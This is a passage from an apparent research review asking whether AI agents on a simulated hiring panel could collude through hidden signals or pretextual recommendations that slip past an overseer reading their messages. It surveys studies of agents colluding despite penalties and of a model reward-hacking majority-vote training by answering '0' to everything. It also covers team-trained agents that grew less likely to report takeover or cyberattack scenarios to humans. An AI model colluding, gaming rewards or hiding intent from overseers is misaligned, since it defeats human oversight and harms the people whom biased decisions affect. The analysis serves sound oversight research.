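Language models might not respond to penalties as the arithmetic assumes, and the evidence is mixed. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models run competing firms in a simulated market. Sanctions triggered by signs of coordination in the public market results cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. Because the sanctions depended on the firms' market behavior, the firms could not have avoided them by sending more discreet messages.

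*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) had less success with penalties. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that forbade them to accept it without seeing a complete log, but the log was always too long to send. A correct verdict on the work earned 10 points, so the agents learned to accept it anyway. Cahyono then deducted 10 points each time they did so. Agents could no longer gain points by accepting, but the three models tested still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the penalty. When a message also told them which rule they had broken, the rates fell to 19%, 82% and 86%.

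The fine didn't work as expected in that experiment, even though the detection rate was 100%. All the pairs were already in the habit of colluding, and a fine from the beginning might have prevented that. The explanation also mattered more than the points, at least for the model that dropped to 19%.

Other simulations have produced agents that hardly react to punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a study of a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Warnings do not seem much more reliable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents they were being watched generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent colluded significantly more after being told that its thoughts would be monitored.

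The penalty in the worked example is therefore better understood as how much a penalty affects the agent's behaviour than as the number the employer announces. The arithmetic is better at predicting what reinforcement learning would favour than what a model will do when it reads about a reward in its prompt.

### Both agents have to change at once

Even when a hidden signal would earn the agents more, they may not find it. Suppose they have already settled on choosing the first applicant, for 1.5 points a pair. The education agent then starts voting for the Northfield graduate and hinting at the university, but its partner ignores the hints. They now agree only half the time, which leaves 0.5 points from the bonus, minus 0.2 for the risk of detection, so their payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

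If the work-history agent starts reading hints into messages that contain none while its partner keeps choosing the first applicant, they again agree half the time, and the payoff falls to 0.25. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. An established convention is therefore a real obstacle to the signal, because the agents would have to adopt it together.

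A signal is easier to learn when the agents have no convention. They start from 0.5, and at 10% detection any signal that produces the right vote more than about 57% of the time is an improvement. A biased education agent might already write slightly more warmly about Northfield graduates, and training could strengthen that tendency. The agents' behaviour before training could therefore decide whether they end up with a signal or a convention. Many models already lean towards the first applicant in a list, which gives the convention an advantage.

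A capable agent might work out by reasoning, without trial and error, what its partner would understand. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents could recognise willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without any instruction to signal, and that many of these exchanges escaped detection. That makes the last premise of the argument more plausible than it was in 2024. But recognising a partner is easier than telling that partner in every case, with 90% reliability, which applicant went to Northfield.

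### The easier option: a recommendation with a pretext

A serious objection is that the education agent does not need a code. It can recommend an applicant and give a pretext, such as the second candidate's stronger coursework. If the partner always follows the recommendation and the overseer never objects, the agents earn the full 2 points, compared with 1.8 for the hidden signal, and they need no shared background.

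The unanimity reward makes this even easier. The work-history agent loses a point whenever the votes differ, so it has a strong reason to follow any clear recommendation, even if it finds the argument unconvincing. The pretext is only needed to mislead the overseer. Motwani and colleagues also mention no rule against recommendations when they describe their overseer, and praise for someone's coursework names no university or company.

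In the worked example, the hidden signal does better than the pretext only if the overseer penalises more than 10% of pretexts, or if the partner follows fewer than about 93% of recommendations. The partner might reject a recommendation if its own half of the file pointed strongly to the other applicant. Otherwise, the pretext fails only if the overseer recognises it as a pretext, which takes more than reading the messages.

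An overseer that sees only the conversation cannot tell whether the second candidate's coursework really was stronger. It would first need the academic records. Motwani and colleagues raise a related problem when they discuss overseers that rephrase messages. If an agent's choices depend on events the overseer cannot observe, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a choice served the task or a hidden purpose.

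A true reason can still be a pretext. The applications in the experiment were similar, but an agent can nearly always find some real difference between two similar applicants. To detect a pretext, the overseer would have to compare many cases and check whether the education agent applies its reasons evenly. If it praises statistics courses when a Northfield graduate has taken them but ignores them when the rival has, the courses are probably not the real reason. Even then, the agent's explanation might be hard to refute. As *Communication and deniability* points out, a speaker can in theory always deny having meant what the audience inferred, although some denials are much less credible than others.

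A more direct check is to change only the university in the file. If the education agent recommends the second candidate when that candidate's university is listed as Northfield, but recommends the first when it is listed as another university, its remarks about coursework do not explain the choice. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so it takes a consistent pattern over many files, rather than a single reversal, to rule out chance.

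This check can also catch a hidden signal if the overseer reruns the whole panel and compares the final votes, because the votes will shift with the university whichever method the agents used. If the overseer compares only the education agent's stated recommendations and reasons, that agent could avoid making a recommendation and tell the other agents the university in some other way. A hidden signal is therefore the agents' best option only when the overseer examines their reasons closely enough to expose a pretext but never tests whether their votes depend on the university.

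## What models learn when agreement is the reward

Economists encountered the problem of empty agreement years before developers began rewarding language models for agreeing with themselves. They wanted to pay people for opinions that nobody could check, such as product reviews, and the simplest method was to pay them for agreeing with each other.

### Paying people to match

Economists call this method output agreement. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish (2004). Two players saw the same picture and scored whenever they typed the same label, which gave the designers a cheap supply of labelled pictures. To make collusion harder, the designers banned some words and paired players at random for each picture.

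Suppose an employer asks two people to rate job applicants as "good" or "weak". Each earns 1 point when their ratings match and nothing when they differ. Half of all impressions are favourable, and the two raters' honest impressions of an applicant match 80% of the time. Each rater then earns, on average:

| | Second rater is honest | Second rater always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater is honest** | 0.8 | 0.5 |
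| **First rater always says "good"** | 0.5 | 1 |

If both raters are honest, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both always say "good", or if both always say "weak". All three are Nash equilibria. In the two where the raters ignore the applicants, each rater gets a reward of 1, which is more than they get by being honest, and the employer learns nothing about them. Economists call these two uninformative equilibria. The hiring panel's empty convention is another example.

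Raters can also become dishonest without colluding. Suppose 90% of impressions are favourable, and a rater with an unfavourable impression knows that her partner will share it only 40% of the time. She will match her partner more often by saying "good", so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but types "lynx" because she expects her partner to do the same.

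A later scheme, peer prediction, treats each rating as a forecast of what the partner will say. A "weak" rating now counts as a forecast that the partner has a 40% chance of saying "weak", and the rater earns more the better that forecast turns out. This makes honesty an equilibrium again. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that the uninformative equilibria survive and that honesty is typically not the best-paid one. With a standard scoring formula, the honest raters in the last example average 0.84 points, while raters who always say "good" get 0.99. (Kong and colleagues also show how to adjust the payments so that honesty pays best.)

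People seem to respond to these incentives, though the evidence is limited. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and colleagues in which participants answered truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. The task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium, so the result might not hold for harder tasks or better-informed people.

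Random pairing helped in the picture game because strangers had no chance to agree on a trick beforehand. It would help much less with two copies of one language model. If the model already tends to prefer the first candidate in a list, both copies share that convention from the start.

### Training a model on its own majority

Developers have used agreement to train language models for the same reason that economists used it to pay people. They often have plenty of questions but no reliable answers. Majority-vote training gets around this by letting the model's own answers vote. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran it as follows:

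1. The model answers a question 16 times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers can differ.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
3. Each response that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.
4. Training compares each reward with the average for that question, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average responses more likely.

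Once all the responses to a question agree, each earns the average reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question.

Rewarding agreement can work well if the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose 7 of 16 responses give the right answer and the other 9 each give a different wrong one. The right answer wins the vote, even though most responses are wrong. But the reward never depends on the truth, so a wrong answer also wins if it is the most common.

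Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that majority-vote training drives a model towards whichever answer it already considers most likely. Call that answer $y^*$, and let $\pi_t(y^*)$ be the probability that the model gives it after $t$ updates. Each update changes the logarithm of this probability by approximately

$$\ln \pi_{t+1}(y^*) - \ln \pi_t(y^*) \approx \eta \, \pi_t(y^*) \, \lVert \nabla \ln \pi_t(y^*) \rVert^2$$

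where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the last factor measures how sensitive the probability is to the parameters. Other answers add nothing to the right-hand side because they earn no reward. The right-hand side is positive, so the favourite becomes more likely with every update. Its probability cannot exceed 1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to 1.

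The written proof is missing a step here, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. The step is easy to add. In the simplified model, the right-hand side shrinks to zero only as the probability approaches 1, so the favourite's probability cannot level off at, say, 80%.

The proof also assumes that the favourite wins every vote. In practice it sometimes loses, but this slows the shift toward it only early in training. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins a vote among 15 responses about 79% of the time. Once training has raised its share to 70%, it wins about 95% of the time. A lucky run of early votes could still make the right answer the favourite, but this becomes less likely as the wrong answer's share grows.

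### The model that answered zero

Zhang and colleagues warned that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. Less than a year later, Rahman and colleagues reported a model that did almost exactly this.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on science questions with the majority-vote reward. Its test scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. They print two of its responses from step 846. In one, about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, about the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula. It then gave "0" as the final answer to both and received full reward because all its other responses also gave "0".

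This outcome is stranger than the one the proof predicts. Zhang and colleagues treat each question as having separate parameters, so the model should settle on whichever answer was already its most common for that question. "0" was presumably never the most common answer to the sugar question, since even the late reasoning led to 68.4 grams. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit of writing "0" can spread from one question to the next. Once the model writes "0" for every question, its responses always agree and always earn the full reward.

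A hiring panel of AI agents could fail in the same way, discussing both applicants sensibly and then voting for whoever came first. An overseer who read only the discussion would see nothing wrong.

Most of the other models Rahman and colleagues tested also did badly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct earned more and more reward on maths questions while its test scores fell. Only the maths-specialised Qwen models, which had seen far more mathematics before this training began, improved under the majority vote.

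Rahman and colleagues think the difference lies in whether a model's reasoning actually supports its answers. To test this, they took a Llama model without instruction training and fine-tuned it on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. The model then learned from majority votes, and it learned more if it had first been trained on a large amount of extra mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help, even with the extra text. The results of majority-vote training therefore depend heavily on the model it starts with.

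### Agreement rises faster than accuracy

A model can also fall well short of its potential without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American math contest, and tracked the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training on the correct answers. The share soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

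Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on easier tests. The last column gives the improvement from training on the majority vote as a share of the improvement from training on correct answers.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After majority-vote training | After training on correct answers | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hardest) | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
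| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

Majority voting nearly tripled accuracy on the hardest test, a gain that learning only to agree would not have produced. It helped most where the model was already right most of the time, and its most common answers were therefore likely to be correct.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse voting did, because the model trained on correct answers practised on the test questions themselves and could memorise some of them. Yang and colleagues present that model's scores as an upper bound.

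### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training can change a model's most common answer to a question as well as make the existing one more frequent. In work by Zuo and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the model's most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a convincing explanation. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, 256 in the paper's main experiments, and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect, even on its own question.

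In the first training batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

Wrong votes do serious damage only if they push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to about ten times a single push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Correct votes do share a direction, so in a large batch they drown out scattered errors. Wilson and colleagues show that the misdirected part of the update, measured relative to the update from correct labels, approaches

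$$R \to \varepsilon \, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

as the batch grows. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of an error and of a correct adjustment, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely errors and correct adjustments line up across questions. If the errors don't line up at all, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes, however many votes are wrong. If they line up as closely as the correct adjustments and are just as large, then 30% wrong votes leave a misdirected part 30% as large as the correct update. A bigger batch won't remove it.

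The errors Wilson and colleagues measured were scattered. In Qwen3-4B-Base, they lined up about 30 to 60 times less closely than the correct adjustments did, and no more closely than expected from random rewards. Across five models, the average updates from majority votes and from correct answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

They also introduced errors deliberately and found that the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share by a single rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it.

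Correct answers are still a better training signal than majority votes. Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, and over a full training run the model that learned from correct answers ended up ahead. They also expect majority voting to fail when many people or models share a misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

Repetition may explain why Qwen2.5-3B collapsed into answering "0" to everything, an almost perfectly consistent error. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 1,024 questions in batches of 64, so by step 846 it had gone through the set about 53 times.

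A shared bias is also a consistent error. If a model favours Northfield graduates, its wrong votes will repeatedly favour them, so the errors should add up instead of cancelling out. Training on agreement would then probably strengthen the bias. This prediction follows directly from Wilson and colleagues' explanation, but they studied mathematics problems.

### Samples of one model are not separate agents

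These experiments provide no evidence about hidden signals. The 16 responses all come from one model that reads the same question each time. No response contains a message to another, and there is no overseer to avoid. If the question mentioned Northfield, the model would see the name all 16 times and would have no other agent to tell.

Only the education agent on the hiring panel sees the university, so to test whether a reward for agreement produces hints, researchers would have to train agents that see different facts and can message each other. The majority-vote results show only that such a reward can strengthen habits a model already has or spread one answer across unrelated questions. A panel rewarded for unanimity alone is therefore more likely to settle on a convention that ignores the candidate than to develop hints.

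### Teams that share one reward

Agents that work as a team are a closer comparison, because they can hold different information and talk to each other. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations of agents. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents all use the same parameters and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. They communicate through a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record of work.

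Every agent in a team received the same reward, based on the team's total across the task. Training applied this reward equally to everything the agents wrote, without estimating each agent's contribution. Each team also had a time limit, which made it worthwhile to split up the work.

Unlike a unanimity reward, this reward depends on how well the team does the task. Nine agents who all endorse a faulty proof gain nothing from agreeing, so a convention that produces agreement without improving the work would rarely earn a reward.

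The agents changed how they organised themselves as training went on. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. At first, 71% of the chief executives' plans divided the project by component, with a different specialist building each part. That share fell to 36%, while the share of plans that gave building, testing and reviewing to different agents rose from 22% to 49%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

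The teams also got better results, though much of the gain came from writing more text. On a set of very hard mathematical proofs, a team of eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. But across several tests, a single agent that could write as much text as a whole team achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. The team's main advantage was that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

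Economists would expect some of the specialists to do as little as possible. When nobody can see how hard each person works, everyone is tempted to leave the effort to others, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose nine colleagues divide a bonus equally. An extra hour of work costs one of them 1 point and adds 3 points to the bonus, but her share of that is only a third of a point, so she doesn't work the extra hour.

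Avalon's agents have much less incentive to be idle, because each receives the full team reward instead of a ninth of it, and none loses any reward by working. They could still learn to be idle by accident, because when a team succeeds, training reinforces what every agent did, including the idle ones.

Idleness of this kind can be hard to train away. Suppose a team succeeds 62% of the time when a certain specialist works hard and 60% of the time when it does nothing. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 5,000 runs of each kind. Another model, Kimi K2.5, avoided the problem because its developers trained only the agent that coordinates the others. Zarov and colleagues relied on large batches of runs instead.

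The main reported changes were that agents reviewed more of each other's work, offered more help and spent more of their reasoning on what their teammates were doing. This suggests that free-riding did not dominate, although a score for the whole team cannot rule out that some specialists contributed little.

A more worrying change appeared when Zarov and colleagues tested, in three scenarios, whether the agents would report wrongdoing to humans. In the scenarios about a takeover and a cyberattack, the agents became less likely during training to tell a human what was going on. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting dipped and then recovered. The agents still almost always refused to take part in harmful actions themselves, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused at every stage of training.

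Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. The decline was not hidden signalling, since an agent can fail to alert a human without sending a teammate a secret message. If their explanation is right, agents that an employer rewards only for their votes on a hiring panel might also become less likely to report a colleague's bias, even if they never learned to hide their own.

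## How agents come to share a meaning without arranging it

A hidden signal is useless if its recipient misreads it. In the worked example, hinting is worthwhile only if the work-history agent votes for the Northfield graduate more than 90% of the time, but nobody tells that agent what its partner's hints mean. Agents that can't openly agree on a code might still come to share one, either because similar training leads them to interpret a message the same way or because they work together long enough to learn from their successes and failures.

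### A shared bias is not a shared language

Through fine-tuning on the skewed hiring records, both agents learn that an applicant's university predicts the decision, which could give them a reason to communicate the university. But the records contain universities, jobs and decisions, and no messages between agents, so the work-history agent can't learn from them that a particular remark means "Northfield".

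Conversely, two copies of a model fine-tuned on balanced records might interpret each other's hints correctly but gain nothing from them, because the university would no longer affect their score.

The argument for hidden signals depends on the agents sharing both a bias about applicants and expectations about what messages mean. An employer could easily create the shared bias without the shared expectations by buying agents from two companies and fine-tuning both on the same records. The agents' expectations would come mostly from earlier training, which the two companies did separately. Two copies of one model are more likely to share both the bias and the expectations, though even copies disagree surprisingly often about what a message means.

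### Options that stand out

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People do much better, because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The rules don't favour these numbers, but each person expects the other to notice them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

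Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If $m_j$ of $n$ respondents choose answer $j$, this is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

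For example, if seven of ten respondents choose the same one of five options and the other three each choose a different remaining option, the index is 42/90, or about 47%. Random choice would give about 20%.

When asked to coordinate, the models in the main comparison were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often relied on cultural knowledge, while the models relied more on the order of the options and other surface patterns. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups did. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above.

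More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list. On a hiring panel, that habit would be a convention with no meaning, so a focal point can settle a vote without any signal. Hinting at a candidate's university is harder because the agents have to agree on which message stands for which fact, and several pairings may work equally well.

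### GPT-4 and its copies

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested how often two copies of GPT-4 could agree without any contact. The copies chose the same number about half the time. When they had to choose a scheme for disguising messages, they named the same simple scheme about 56% of the time, but agreed on the steps of a complex one only about 16% of the time.

Those figures come from the model's default setting, in which its choice of words is partly random. With randomness at its minimum, agreement was 40% on simple schemes and 20% on complex ones. The sample prompts for the two roles were worded differently, and a less random model may repeat the same mismatch more consistently, which could explain the surprising drop in agreement on simple schemes.

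A pair that agreed on a scheme 56% of the time and otherwise guessed between two applicants would be right 78% of the time, which is too low for the hiring panel. But a pair that did agree could keep using its scheme, so 56% is closer to the chance of starting with a shared scheme than to the success rate over many decisions. Naming a scheme is also easier than using it, and GPT-4's instructions specified exactly what kind of thing it had to agree on, while agents on a hiring panel would have to work that out themselves.

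### One light, two meanings

Newer models still have trouble agreeing on a meaning in advance. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on nine small cooperative games. In zero-shot coordination, separately developed agents must work together the first time they meet. Researchers compare an agent's score when paired with itself (self-play) to its score when paired with an independently produced partner (cross-play).

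The simplest example is a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side without losing points, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can end the game early for a reward of one point or less.

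The light would work perfectly if both players knew whether "on" meant cat or dog, but the rules don't say. If they read it the same way with probability $p$, and Bob always guesses, the light is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so the light is the better choice only if $p$ is above 75%. For strangers with no reason to prefer either meaning, $p$ is 50%, and the light earns them 0 points on average.

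In one version of the test, each model wrote a program containing a strategy for both players. Hayler and colleagues then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another:

| Model | Both players from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
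| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The self-play scores are high because a single program can choose the meaning for both players. Programs by different models did about as well as if each had picked a meaning by tossing a coin. The middle column is the most relevant to a hiring panel built from one model, and its scores vary widely between models. Gemini's programs all chose the same meaning, while Claude's mostly contradicted each other. These averages are rough because each model has only six programs, which form three pairs, but using the same model twice clearly does not guarantee a shared meaning.

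Models that played the game directly, without writing a program, made similar mistakes. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary but still decided that "on" usually meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to only about 5%. The rest of the time, it acted as if it and its copy had a convention, but it had none and switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

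Labels also changed what the models did, even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red light and a blue light rather than between "on" and "off". Some programs matched the options alphabetically, which is fragile because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Labels can help agents choose the same convention. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, alphabetical order favoured one of them, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points out of 10. The average fell to 6.48 in another version, where only one convention could earn the full 10 points and alphabetical order favoured a different one. So models can share a focal meaning, but whether it helps them depends on how the options happen to be named.

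Newer models are not consistently better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the light in at least roughly 90% of games, however much it reasoned. Claude Opus 5 relied on it in every game at low reasoning effort but in only 26% at high effort, when it usually removed the wall instead. It had become better at avoiding a signal that its partner might misread, but not necessarily better at signalling.

### Learning from success and failure

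The problem is much easier when the agents play repeatedly. Suppose Alice switches on the light for a cat and Bob guesses dog. If Alice keeps her rule and Bob changes his reading, they will succeed next time. If both change at once, they will fail again, but they will have more experience to learn from.

Hayler and colleagues tested this with a ten-round version of the game that used different objects. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100, although the same model had averaged −0.75 in single games of Cat & Dog. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Playing safe in every round would have earned 50, and both models scored exactly that when given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

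Learned conventions can be incomplete. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues had two GPT-3.5-Turbo models play a game with five colours and seven names. One model saw a colour and sent a name, and the other had to work out the colour from the name. Because the models were closed, the researchers trained them with pseudo-reinforcement learning, keeping the best of five runs for each colour.

After two cycles of this, the sender had a separate name for each of three colours but used "William" for both red and blue, and the receiver always read "William" as blue. If the colours were equally common, the receiver would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Three names were still unused, so the models could have given every colour its own name. In later runs they sometimes did, but Motwani and colleagues could not make this happen reliably.

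Models had modest success in the colour game, although models of the same generation failed on the hiring panel. The game rewarded the models directly for getting a message across, and they did not have to disguise it as ordinary comment on a job applicant.

More recent models can do something similar without any change to their parameters. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents play 200 rounds of a signalling game. The sender described one of eight objects using a few meaningless symbols, and the receiver chose among four candidates. Both then saw the correct answer. Agents that could see only their last 20 rounds improved from 40% accuracy in the first 50 rounds to 66% in the last 50. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy reached about 87% in the best arrangement, in which each agent also kept private notes.

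The codes were often ambiguous. Among the agents without notes, about three quarters of the objects had the same usual message as another object. The receiver could still often choose correctly, because the other object might not be among the four it was choosing from. A hiring panel chooses between only two candidates, so an ambiguous code could work better there. But Talebirad and colleagues had told their agents to develop a consistent code, and a panel would have to develop one without that instruction.

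Agents can also learn to understand each other in ordinary language. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of players ten ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes. One player described a figure and the other had to pick it out. Over 50 turns, pairs of GPT-5 agents went from 56% accuracy to 99%, while pairs of people went from 81% to 93%. Pairs of one agent and one person started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

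Style accounts for some of that gap, since people mostly compared the figures to familiar things and GPT-5 mostly described shapes. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, which helped a little, but mixed pairs still lagged behind. The researchers think partners also need to interpret what they see in similar ways. If so, a human overseer might sometimes misjudge what a message means to two copies of one model. However, the experiment did not test hidden meanings, because the descriptions were open and detailed.

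Models did less well in other studies of such games. Jones and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI agents became less accurate over time. According to Jones and colleagues, *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) found that models did not develop conventions until training rewarded them for being both successful and brief.

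*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents can succeed in these games without forming conventions specific to their partner. If any copy of the model could understand their messages, an overseer built on the same model might understand them too.

### Reacting to a message without understanding it

A message can change what its recipient does even if the two agents don't share a meaning for it. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Numbers Start Talking*, using four models and four standard games about cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing whether to cooperate, each agent sent its partner ten numbers, and the instructions gave the numbers no meaning.

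The agents favored a few numbers. In single games with ordinary decimal numbers, the five most common made up 65% to 100% of everything they sent, and the most common were usually payoffs from the game.

Buscemi and colleagues then tested whether a recipient's decision depended on the numbers it received. They found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and assigned personality. When a computer program supplied random numbers instead, they found no link in any of 53 combinations.

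But a link also appeared in 23 of 57 combinations when the instructions had only asked the agents for random numbers, so the agents didn't need to be trying to communicate to produce it. Some of the link may not have come from the partner's message, because the second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own. The first agent may partly have been reacting to the numbers it had sent.

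The numbers also did not reliably predict what an agent would do. In one game, the cooperative agent sent the same numbers and received the same reply in 18 runs, then cooperated in nine of them. The effect on cooperation also differed between models. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to features of the messages, and they do not claim to have found a shared code. For the hiring panel, a change in the work-history agent's votes after a message would therefore not be enough to establish a signal, because the votes would also have to vary with the candidate's university.

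### What has changed since 2024

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) reported that some pairs of frontier models learned from shared success feedback to pass on information that the sender had been told to withhold, while other models stayed near chance.

Motwani and colleagues attributed the failed one-bit test from 2024 to a lack of capability in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and similar models. Some current models can learn to convey forbidden information, so that negative result is now much less reassuring. Anyone who still expects a hiring panel to be free of hidden signals needs another reason, such as the agents having nothing to gain from them.

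If agents can develop a meaning through experience, they don't need a shared bias to help them understand each other's hints. The bias then matters mainly because it gives them a reason to communicate the university.

The new result does not show that a hiring panel would behave this way, because the study had no shared bias from skewed data and no unanimous vote. Agents rewarded for unanimity might settle on an empty convention before they learned a signal.

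Whether a panel can learn from experience also depends on how the employer runs it. Agents that keep a record of earlier cases, or are trained further on their results, can build on past successes. Agents that start afresh with every pair of applicants can rely only on their existing expectations, and in Cat & Dog those expectations often failed even between copies of the same model. Motwani and colleagues do not report whether their hiring agents remembered earlier cases, so the test may have failed because the agents lacked practice, ability, or both.

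## Biased unanimous decisions without hidden signals

A panel can repeatedly vote for the Northfield graduate without ever developing a hidden signal. The education agent recommends the graduate and its partner defers, with no hidden meaning in their messages. Groups of language models often agree in this way, so a biased unanimous vote is evidence of signalling only if ordinary discussion cannot explain it.

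### Facts that stay with one agent

Psychologists use a task called the hidden profile to study how group discussion goes wrong. In this task, the facts that all members know favour a wrong answer, and the right answer appears only when members pool the facts that each knows alone.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to it. Each agent then has one fact of its own:

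- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Each fact alone supports few conclusions, but together the first two mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

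People find such tasks hard too. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked far more about shared facts than about unique ones, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all knew all the facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 groups of three people worked on a hidden-profile hiring decision.

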